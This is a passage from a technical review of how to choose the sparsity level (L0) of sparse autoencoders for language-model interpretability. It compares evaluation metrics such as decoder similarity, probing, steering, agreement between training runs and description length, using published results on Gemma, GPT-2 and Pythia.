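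TPP deserves less weight than the others for a different reason. When Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained model with SAEs for its untrained version, the untrained model's SAEs got *higher* TPP scores, while SCR and sparse probing scores were much higher for the trained model's. They warn against comparing TPP scores across models, because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. Even so, a high TPP score evidently doesn't require latents that match anything the model has learned.

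They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise, but argue that any single score combining the tests would need arbitrary weights. The compromise therefore depends on which tests someone includes. A researcher who wants to edit facts might prefer an L0 of 400, and one who wants to read the latents might prefer 40. These results are not evidence that 50 to 150 is the true L0 of Gemma 2 2B. The design of the SAE can also matter more than L0. On SCR and absorption, Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30–40%.

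The results also may not transfer to other models. On the smaller Pythia-160M, the tests based on labelled concepts showed substantially different patterns, and the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work.

### Do interpretability scores predict steering?

Automated interpretability is the test that most favours a low L0, and many researchers treat a high score on it as a general sign of quality. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820.

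The interpretability score comes from *SAEBench*. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it. A second language model, the judge, uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Ten of the passages are random, so for a latent that rarely fires, a judge that always answered "no" would score about 71%. This leaves a fairly narrow range for differences between SAEs.

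To compute the steering score, Wang and colleagues steered the model with one latent at a time while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. They tried six steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions and reported its results on the other half.

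Kendall's τ between the two scores would be 1 if both ranked the SAEs in the same order, −1 if the orders were opposite and 0 if they were unrelated. Across all 90 SAEs, it was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

The relationship depended strongly on sparsity:

| L0 | τ, all latents | p-value | τ, after selecting latents | p-value |
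|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.37 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Interpretability predicted steering fairly well at an L0 of 50, but the two had no clear relationship at 160 and above. Each row includes only 15 SAEs, so the estimates are rough, and the negative values could easily be due to chance.

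The result at an L0 of 50 could also be due to differences between language models. The 15 SAEs in each row come from three models, and if the SAEs for one model did better on both scores, τ would be positive even if interpretability made no difference to steering within a model. Wang and colleagues also calculated τ separately for each model and found values from 0.22 to 0.46, but those figures combine SAEs at all six L0 values. Comparing SAEs with the same model and the same L0 would leave only five per group, one for each design.

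The right-hand half of the table uses latents selected for steering. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. They then tested groups of latents that caused large changes and kept the best group for each SAE. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, though scores remained low on a scale that goes up to 2. Among the selected latents, the overall τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

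A likely reason for the weak relationship is that the two scores depend on different parts of a latent. The interpretability score depends on when the latent fires, which the encoder determines, while steering uses only the decoder direction. In the absorption example, the snake latent fires only on "snake", so it would get an excellent description, but steering with it would also push the model towards other words that begin with S.

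These correlations show only how well one score predicts the other, not which L0 steers best. But they do weaken the case for using interpretability scores to justify a low L0 for steering. It would be better to measure steering directly at each L0.

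## Overlap between the latents themselves

The tests in the previous section need labelled concepts or a judge model. Researchers who have neither can still compare latents with one another by checking whether their decoder directions are similar, whether different inputs activate the same latents, and whether the same latents reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random initialization.

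### Similarity between decoder directions

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions should be partly aligned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose *decoder similarity*, written c_dec, as a sign of mixing. It is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = (sum of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Here vᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. In the three-latent dictionary from the first section, c_dec is 0 when the decoder directions lie along the three axes. If the first latent tilts to (0.8, 0.6, 0), its cosine with the "starts with C" latent is 0.6. The cosines of the other two pairs stay at 0, so c_dec is 0.2.

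Their justification starts with perpendicular features, one per latent, plus a common feature g that has no latent of its own. Suppose each latent picks up some of g:

vᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

The directions fᵢ, fⱼ and g are all perpendicular to each other, so vᵢ and vⱼ share only g, and their cosine is γᵢγⱼ. The absolute value matters because one latent may contain a positive amount of g and another a negative amount.

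The overlap between latents can't be zero in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. For random directions in d dimensions, the average absolute cosine similarity is √(2/(πd)), or about 0.017 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

c_dec is much more sensitive to widespread mixing than to mixing in a few latents. If every latent contains g with γ = 0.2, c_dec rises from 0.017 to about 0.040. With γ = 0.1, it rises only to 0.0185. If only a tenth of the latents contain g with γ = 0.2, just 1% of pairs share it, and c_dec hardly changes.

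A low value also isn't evidence that an SAE has found any features, because a decoder frozen at random directions would score 0.017 at any K.

### Where decoder similarity is lowest

On the synthetic model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated c_dec for BatchTopK SAEs at a range of L0s, using five training runs. It was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result, and the minimum stayed near 11 when they reduced the space to 40 dimensions so that the features overlapped. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the lower L0 that suits that width.

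They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, with three runs at each L0. Plotted against L0, c_dec has a clear minimum for Llama. For Gemma, it rises sharply at low L0, but the rest of the curve is long and shallow and contains the minimum. On both models, the bend just before c_dec jumps is near an L0 of 200. Sparse probing performance across more than 100 tasks also peaks there.

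On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Probes that could use 16 latents had F1 scores from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so a poor L0 lowered F1 only modestly on this test.

The match between the bend and the probing peak is the best evidence that c_dec is useful outside synthetic data. But the bend has no exact definition, so someone who already knows where the probing peak is could easily place the bend there. A stricter test would be to fix a rule for locating the bend and then apply it to new models.

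Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider c_dec more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, than for finding the best one, because some curves are nearly flat over a wide range. It also agrees imperfectly with probing, particularly at high L0. They recommend using it alongside probing where labels exist, and see the strongest case for it where labels are missing, as in SAEs for biology or chemistry models.

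Their claim that most SAEs are too sparse relies on these curves. They estimate the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at around 200 to 250, while most of the SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. However, the best L0 depends on the model and the SAE's width, and those SAEs vary in both, so results from one layer of one model can't show that they are all too sparse.

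### Should related features be perpendicular?

c_dec treats any similarity between directions as a fault. This is reasonable only if the model's own features are nearly perpendicular, which the proof assumes and the synthetic models mostly satisfy by design.

Some features aren't orthogonal. In the small network that stored five features as a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so a perfect dictionary would have a c_dec of 0.56. The dense latents that come in nearly opposite pairs are another example. A language model might also store "cat" and "dog" as directions that both contain some "animal". Latents that matched those directions exactly would be correct, but they would raise c_dec just as mixing does.

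This may not matter much for choosing L0. If pairs of related features are a small share of all pairs, and an SAE finds the same ones at every L0, they raise c_dec by about the same amount at each L0 and don't change where it is lowest. It matters more when someone compares SAE designs or tries to lower c_dec directly.

*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines several fine-tuned copies of a language model into one. It trains SAEs on *task vectors*, the differences between the weights of each fine-tuned copy and those of the original model. The training loss penalizes decoder directions that are not perpendicular to each other.

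The penalty lowered the similarity between directions from 0.0224 to 0.0176, but the share of variance left unexplained rose from 1.1% to 15.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower error without the penalty to a more redundant dictionary. Another possible explanation is that the task vectors contain related directions, which the penalty prevents the latents from matching. If the directions have 1,536 entries, like the activations of the model they used (Qwen2.5-1.5B), random directions would have a similarity of 0.020. The penalty would then have made the latents less similar to each other than random directions are, which is hard to justify as a description of the data.

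### Overlap between sets of active latents

Two inputs can activate the same latents even if all the decoder directions are perpendicular. *Jaccard overlap* measures this by dividing the number of latents that both inputs activate by the number that at least one of them activates. If one input activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates latents 3, 4 and 5, the overlap is 1/5.

Some overlap occurs by chance. If each input activates K of n latents at random, the two sets have K²/n latents in common on average, and their overlap is about

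K / (2n − K)

This is 0.067 when 256 of 2,048 latents are active, but only 0.002 when 64 of 16,384 are, so a raw overlap is hard to interpret without knowing K and the total number of latents.

The formula also assumes that all latents fire equally often, which can be badly wrong. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* includes Top-K SAEs with K = 256 and 2,048 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. Across a million tokens, 99.3% of the latents fired at least once, but 75.4% fired less than a tenth as often as they would have if all latents fired equally often.

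The remaining quarter, about 500 latents, must therefore account for at least 92% of all activations, and each fires on average on nearly half of all tokens. Two unrelated tokens would then share about 110 of their 256 active latents, an overlap of roughly 0.28. Someone who observed an overlap of 0.2 and compared it with 0.067 would conclude that the inputs were related, even though they overlapped less than two random tokens would. Measuring the chance level on random pairs of real inputs is safer.

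These SAEs are unusual because K is half the number of dimensions, and latents may be used more evenly at ordinary settings. Some features really are more common than others, so even use is not a goal in itself. Adding a penalty on the squares of the latents' values left almost no latents below a tenth of the even rate, but lowered the variance explained from 90.0% to 84.6%.

The study mainly examines an SAE that adds random noise to the pre-activations before selecting the top K. In one such SAE, two passes over the *same* token had an overlap of 0.109, barely above chance. The noise was 80 to 540 times the gap between the weakest pre-activation selected and the strongest one left out. Ordinary SAEs don't add this noise, but with a gap this narrow, a slight change to an input can replace some of the weakest active latents. Each replacement lowers Jaccard overlap as much as replacing the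 strongest latent would.

Zhang and colleagues use low overlap between tasks as evidence of disentanglement. The active entries of two task vectors had a Jaccard overlap of 0.203 before encoding, compared with 0.052 for the active latents in the SAE.

Since 8.33% of latents are active, two random sets would have an overlap of 0.043, so the tasks overlapped little more than they would by chance. However, the drop from 0.203 may come largely from sparsity. If a third of the raw entries counted as active, two unrelated tasks would have an overlap of 0.2 before encoding.

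The merged models don't clearly show a benefit from the lower overlap. Their average score on mathematics, coding and instruction following was 31.6 with the SAE and 31.0 with a random projection in its place. In a separate test of the SAE's settings, the standard deviation across repeated runs was about 1 point at the default K. Changing K from 8 to 64 moved the average by less than 0.2.

### Matching latents from two training runs

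Nelson and colleagues measured how many active latents two separately trained SAEs have in common. Other researchers compare the dictionaries themselves. Two SAEs list their latents in different orders, so researchers have to match them first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, proceed as follows:

1. Train two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.
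2. Compute the cosine between every decoder direction in the first SAE and every one in the second.
3. Apply the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine.
4. Do the same with the encoder weights.
5. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

On Pythia-160M, two Top-K SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these still had clear, accurate descriptions, so one training run can miss concepts that another finds.

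Chance can't explain the shared latents, because with 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given latent would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. But a threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A latent for "country" has a cosine of 0.71 with one that blends "country" and "starts with C" equally, so a clean latent and a mixed one could count as the same.

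The matching rule also affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the strict count, which requires encoder and decoder to agree, and a looser one that requires only a decoder cosine above 0.7. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so two latents can match even if their directions are opposite and have opposite effects when added to an activation.

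Neither count measures whether matched latents affect the model in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also compares how the model's output changes when each latent in a pair is removed. On DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, interprets low agreement between runs (an average matched cosine of about 0.35) to mean that the runs find different but equally valid decompositions. Equal validity needs separate evidence, because two poor dictionaries would also disagree.

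### How agreement depends on K

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They call a latent *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared different designs, all with 16,384 latents:

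| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-K | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |

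With Top-K, agreement falls steadily as K rises. Paulo and Belrose found the same on Pythia-160M. They also found that agreement falls with more latents and rises with longer training. BatchTopK was almost identical to Top-K at an L0 of 64. JumpReLU's agreement hardly changed, however, and at 90.2% of variance explained, its share of stable latents was about 10 percentage points higher than Top-K's. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't always come with lower agreement.

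Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit leaves training less freedom to reach different solutions. This fits the earlier finding that several dictionaries can have the same error when L0 is too high. Each run may then settle on a different one.

Choosing a small K for this reason alone would be a mistake. When L0 is too low, the correlations in the data determine which mixture of features has the lowest error, so every run may learn the same mixture. In the earlier example with two features and one active latent, two well-trained SAEs would agree on both latents, and neither would have a latent for feature 2. Choosing L0 by agreement may therefore give a value below the one at which c_dec is lowest. Measuring agreement on synthetic data at L0 values below, at and above the true one would test this.

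### What the unstable latents represent

Unstable latents matter less to the model than stable ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set of SAEs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and more often tracked surface patterns such as word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much less.

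But as a group, unstable latents occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane.

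With 20 directions in one plane, many different sets of latents can reconstruct the same points. These features also have large cosines with one another, so even a correct dictionary would have a raised c_dec. If a model has groups of features like this, interpreting the whole plane may make more sense than interpreting any single latent in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

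They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few latents were stable across runs, although automated descriptions of them could still score well. Comparing runs can therefore reveal a failure that interpretability scores don't detect.

### Mixtures that go undetected

The table gives the results to expect from four idealized dictionaries.

| Dictionary | c_dec | Agreement between runs | Disentangled |
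|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, never trained | Random level | None | No |
| Many latents contain the same common feature, in every run | High | High | No |
| Each latent merges two features that always occur together | Low | High | No |
| One latent per feature, but many features are related | Raised | High if training finds the features | Yes |

The first two dictionaries each fail one of the two tests, c_dec or agreement, so using both tests catches them. The third dictionary passes both. If one latent stands for "knight and horse" and another for "wheel and handlebars", their directions can be perpendicular, and the same training pressure to learn them applies in every run.

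Jaccard overlap also can't detect when latents merge two features that always occur together. If every latent does this, each input has half as many active latents as it would with separate ones, but the ratio of shared latents to all active latents stays the same. As with map overlap, only inputs that contain one feature without the other can reveal the merging.

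## Choosing a sparsity level step by step

No single measurement identifies the best L0. Decoder similarity and agreement between runs both miss latents that merge features, labelled tests cover only the concepts someone has listed, and reconstruction can improve while latents get worse. A trainer can still narrow the choice by ruling out bad values with cheap measurements and comparing the rest with more expensive ones:

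1. Fix the model, layer, training data and dictionary width, because the best L0 depends on all of them.
2. Train SAEs at widely spaced L0 values, each about double the last, with at least three random starts per value. For a language model, these might be 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. For an image generator, they might run from 5 to 160, since published choices include both 10 and 160.
3. Calculate decoder similarity (c_dec) for every SAE and discard the L0 values where it jumps. Set the cut-off in advance, for example at 10% above the lowest value, because it is easy to see a bend in the right place after looking at the probing results.
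4. Compare the remaining values on tests that suit the purpose. For language models, these usually include sparse probing and loss recovered. For images, they include map overlap and map coverage, with the same number of maps at every K and a chance level calculated from maps of different pictures.
5. Train a few more SAEs at L0 values close to the best one.
6. Publish the results for every L0, including the spread between runs.

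In step 4, loss recovered works better as a minimum that every candidate has to meet than as a score to maximize. It generally rises with L0, so choosing the highest score would nearly always mean choosing the highest L0.

The last step lets readers with other purposes choose their own sparsity level and shows how much the choice matters. If the scores hardly change between 150 and 400, choosing 200 needs no special justification, but a narrow peak would be a reason to do more runs around it.

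Training three SAEs at each of six L0 values takes 18 runs. At 500 million tokens per run, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for two of their sweeps, that is 9 billion tokens. A first sweep may need far fewer. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their test scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million of 500 million tokens. They checked this only for Top-K and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents, and they warn that small later gains in a score can reflect large improvements in quality. The final candidates should therefore get full training.

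### Why to start with a high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training, on their synthetic model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They started one BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and kept them there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

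This is probably because a tight limit rewards mixing, so by the time L0 reaches 11, the latents have settled into a mixed solution that training can't easily undo. A loose limit doesn't reward mixing, so the latents aren't stuck in a mixture when the limit tightens. A final stage longer than 5,000 steps might have repaired more of the damage.

If real models behave the same way, trainers should start each run above the target L0 and lower it gradually. They also shouldn't assume that further training at a higher L0 will repair an SAE trained at a low L0. However, the experiment used only synthetic data, and a high L0 has drawbacks, including latents that fire on interference.

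### Searching for L0 automatically

Since c_dec was lowest at the true L0 in synthetic data, a program could in principle look for that minimum during a single run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this as follows:

1. Start with an L0 that is probably too high.
2. Every 100 training steps, calculate c_dec, averaged over the last 10 steps, and compare it with the previous value.
3. Divide the change in c_dec by the change in L0 to estimate the slope of the curve.
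4. Adjust the slope by 10% of its own size in the direction that favours a lower L0. This keeps the search moving where the curve is nearly flat and the estimates are mostly noise.
5. Give the adjusted slope to Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, which sets the next L0.

Suppose that lowering L0 from 300 to 298 reduces c_dec by 0.0001. The slope is 0.00005, which is positive, so the algorithm lowers L0 again. (The printed formula for step 4 subtracts the 10%. Under ordinary gradient descent this would favour a *higher* L0, so the sign is probably a mistake.)

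The search worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The curve is shallow around the best L0, and c_dec takes many steps to respond to a change, so the search can easily overshoot. If L0 drops below the right value, even temporarily, the SAE may be permanently damaged. The search replaces the choice of L0 with five settings that heavily affected the result: the starting L0, the size of the adjustment, Adam's learning rate, and the smallest and largest changes allowed in L0.

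On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the search could miss the L0 with the best probing results even if better tuning let it find the minimum exactly. That L0 is at the bend in the curve, not at the minimum.

### A worked case: layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B

Two groups have published results for this layer over a wide range of L0 values, so a researcher can follow most of the procedure without training anything. Suppose the researcher wants a BatchTopK SAE that detects concepts in text, and starts with L0 values of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000, the four for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted projection histograms.

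Decoder similarity rules out 10, and the wide histogram and poor probing results rule out 2,000. Of the remaining two, 200 is close to the lowest c_dec, while the hump in the histogram at 750 is ambiguous.

Sparse probing decides the choice because it measures what the researcher needs, and it peaks at around 200, near the bend in the c_dec curve. Choosing by loss recovered alone would probably have led to 750, so it should not be the only criterion. The next step would be to train SAEs at 150, 250 and 300. The choice has a modest effect, since F1 varied by only about 0.06 across the whole sweep.

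Karvonen and colleagues tested the same layer and recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Their SAEs had up to 65,000 latents, but width is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because a wider SAE should need a *higher* L0. The two groups used different tests:

| Evidence for layer 12 | L0 it favours |
|---|---|
| Decoder similarity, BatchTopK | About 200 |
| Decoder similarity, JumpReLU | About 250 to 300 |
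| Probing with 16 latents | Around 200 |
| Probing with one latent | Moderate, with little difference overall |
| Automated interpretability | Low |
| TPP and RAVEL | Above 400 |

The number of latents the probe uses may matter. If a higher L0 spreads a concept over several latents, a probe that uses 16 of them can still do well, but a person looking for one latent per concept can't. The researcher in this example could defend an L0 of 200 for detection with small groups of latents. Someone who preferred 100 because the latents are easier to describe should report how much c_dec rises and how much probing accuracy falls.

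### How the purpose changes the choice

For detecting concepts, the best guide is sparse probing with as many latents as the final detector will use. If labels exist and detection is the only aim, an SAE may be the wrong tool. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two studies in which SAEs did worse than supervised methods, and Karvonen and colleagues say that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their own tests. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

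Tracing a circuit requires an L0 high enough that the SAE's error doesn't account for much of the behaviour. One approach is to repeat the circuit search at several L0 values, leave out the error terms, and choose the lowest L0 at which the circuit is faithful enough. A higher L0 might improve faithfulness but leave too many active latents for a person to follow. Average loss on general text is a poor substitute for this test.

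For steering, the decoder direction matters most, so a low L0 is risky if it makes latents mix features. Interpretability scores are a weak guide to steering, so it makes more sense to test steering directly with SAEs at each L0, using latents that strongly affect the model's output. The test can then measure both the intended change and the damage to the rest of the answer.

### Description length

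Some researchers have tried to replace this kind of comparison with a single criterion. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits at a given accuracy. To send someone an activation, it is enough to name the active latents and give their values, provided the other person has the decoder. With D latents in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂ D bits. If each value takes B bits, the description needs at most about

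L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A lower L0 shortens the list, but keeping the error the same usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each latent longer to name. The shortest description is therefore somewhere between the extremes. With B = 7, the formula gives these figures for GPT-2:

| Method | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Send all 768 numbers in the activation | – | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
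| A separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 7 by log₂ D instead of adding the two. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing.

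They tested the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and L0 values that reached about the same error. They then rounded the latents' values as far as the error allowed and calculated each SAE's description length. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments.

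The result is appealing, but MNIST is far simpler than a language model's activations. The method also requires a set of SAEs with equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it can't choose an L0 for a given width, because at a fixed width each L0 gives a different error.

The shortest description may also fail to separate the features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features that are either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each, or add a third for the combination so that at most one fires at a time. Adding the third latent always lowers L0. To see its effect on description length, suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs. The table shows the average number of bits needed to specify which latents are on.

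| Inputs with both features | One latent per feature | With a latent for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (correlated features) | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Minimizing description length correctly rules out the combined latent when the features are independent, but allows it when they are correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a common combination may warrant its own latent. But if the goal is one latent per feature, the criterion fails when features are correlated, which is when SAEs are most likely to mix them.

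### Approximate feature activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to avoid choosing K. If decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, an activation has the same length as its vector of latent values, by Pythagoras' theorem. Their rule, top-AFA, therefore activates latents one by one, strongest first, until the two lengths roughly match.

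In the three-latent example from the first section, the activation for "Canada" is (4, 3, 1). Its length is 4 with only the strongest latent, 5 with the strongest two, and √26, or about 5.1, with all three. The activation for "France" reaches its full length of 5 with one latent. The rule gives the two tokens different numbers of latents without anyone setting K.

On GPT-2, with 12,288 latents, top-AFA had a lower reconstruction error than Top-K and BatchTopK at two of the three layers in the main comparison (layers 6 and 8). This required an extra loss term that penalizes any difference between the two lengths. The method worked well when this term had a weight of 1/32, but other weights made it worse than ordinary Top-K, and Lee and colleagues don't know why. Anyone using top-AFA therefore still has to tune this weight.

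The theory behind the rule is also weak for real dictionaries. Lee and colleagues prove that if an activation z is an exact sum of decoder directions with strengths f, then

‖z‖² / (1 + ε(h − 1)) ≤ ‖f‖² ≤ ‖z‖² / (1 − ε(h − 1))

where h is the number of latents and ε is the largest cosine between two directions, ignoring sign. The upper limit is valid only if ε(h − 1) is less than 1. With 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, ε can't be lower than about 0.035, so ε(h − 1) is at least 429. Counting only the k active latents gives a better bound, with k in place of h, but even for the best possible dictionary it works only up to about k = 29.

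Matching lengths doesn't prevent mixing either. In the same example, the latent that blends "country" with "starts with C" has the value 5 on "Canada". This is close enough to 5.1 that the rule could stop there, using one mixed latent instead of two or three clean ones. Mixing can occur even when reconstruction error is lower, so the method needs the same disentanglement tests as any other.

### The L0 of released SAEs

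Many researchers use SAEs that someone else trained, so their choice of L0 depends on what is available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, though they counted only those with an L0 recorded in SAELens, a software library for SAEs.

Individual releases fit this pattern. One widely used SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has an L0 of 65. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer, with L0 values from 35 to 44. They also used two Gemma 2 2B SAEs with L0 values of 43 and 42 from Gemma Scope, a large public collection.

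These low values probably reflect what earlier researchers looked for. Karvonen and colleagues note that previous work found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. The lower half of that range may suit someone who reads latents one at a time, even if it is too low for other purposes.

Higher L0 values are available for some layers. The SAEs released with *SAEBench* in 2025 include sets for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. A researcher can calculate c_dec for each SAE in such a set from the decoder weights, without running the language model, and then choose an SAE using the same procedure. The comparison should include only SAEs with the same design, layer and width.

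### Is there one correct L0?

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. Their evidence is about dictionary width, but it is also relevant to L0.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents to it from a wider SAE. In one experiment, adding a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the narrower SAE, so the narrower SAE had missed something. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that met this condition when compared with an SAE with 768, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

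A *meta-SAE*, trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, tested whether that SAE's latents can be broken down. It approximated 49,152 directions using a dictionary of 2,304, with an average of four dictionary entries per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the wide SAE's latents may contain information that these parts leave out.

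Leask and colleagues argue that the pressure for sparsity can lead a wide SAE to store combinations of features as single latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, which lowers the L0. They conclude that no width is right for every task and advise researchers to try several. Since the best L0 depends on width, a model has no single correct L0 either.

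Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a narrower claim, which this objection doesn't refute. They also treat the best L0 as depending on width, and argue only that at a fixed width, too low an L0 makes latents mix features. The "blue square" example illustrates this. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 below 45, so the experiments don't show whether a wide SAE would still store so many combinations at an L0 of 200. Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries that differ only in L0 would help answer this.

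The results from *SAEBench* are harder to reconcile with a single correct L0, because SCR and TPP scores both measure disentanglement but are highest at different L0s for the same width. Flaws in the tests could explain some of this, or latents may need different thresholds, in which case no shared setting suits all of them. The evidence that an L0 can be clearly too low for a given SAE is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular L0 is right.

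### When to change the design instead

Sometimes no L0 gives acceptable results, and a different kind of SAE would help more than further tuning. If some latents in a BatchTopK SAE fire too easily and others too rarely, JumpReLU may help because it gives each latent its own threshold. If simple and complex inputs need very different numbers of latents, BatchTopK is better than Top-K.

Matryoshka SAEs are worth trying when general latents fail to activate on specific cases, a problem called absorption. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up their errors. Raising L0 also reduces absorption, but it may leave too many active latents to read.

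Suppose the token "snake" is represented as the sum of two perpendicular features, "starts with S" and "snake", each with strength 1. The small dictionary has a latent only for "starts with S", and the full one also has a latent for "snake". If the "snake" latent absorbs the "starts with S" feature, the full dictionary reconstructs the token perfectly with one active latent, but the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the "starts with S" latent fires, the small dictionary's error falls to 1 and the full dictionary's is still 0. The combined loss therefore favours keeping the general latent active, even though this requires one more active latent.

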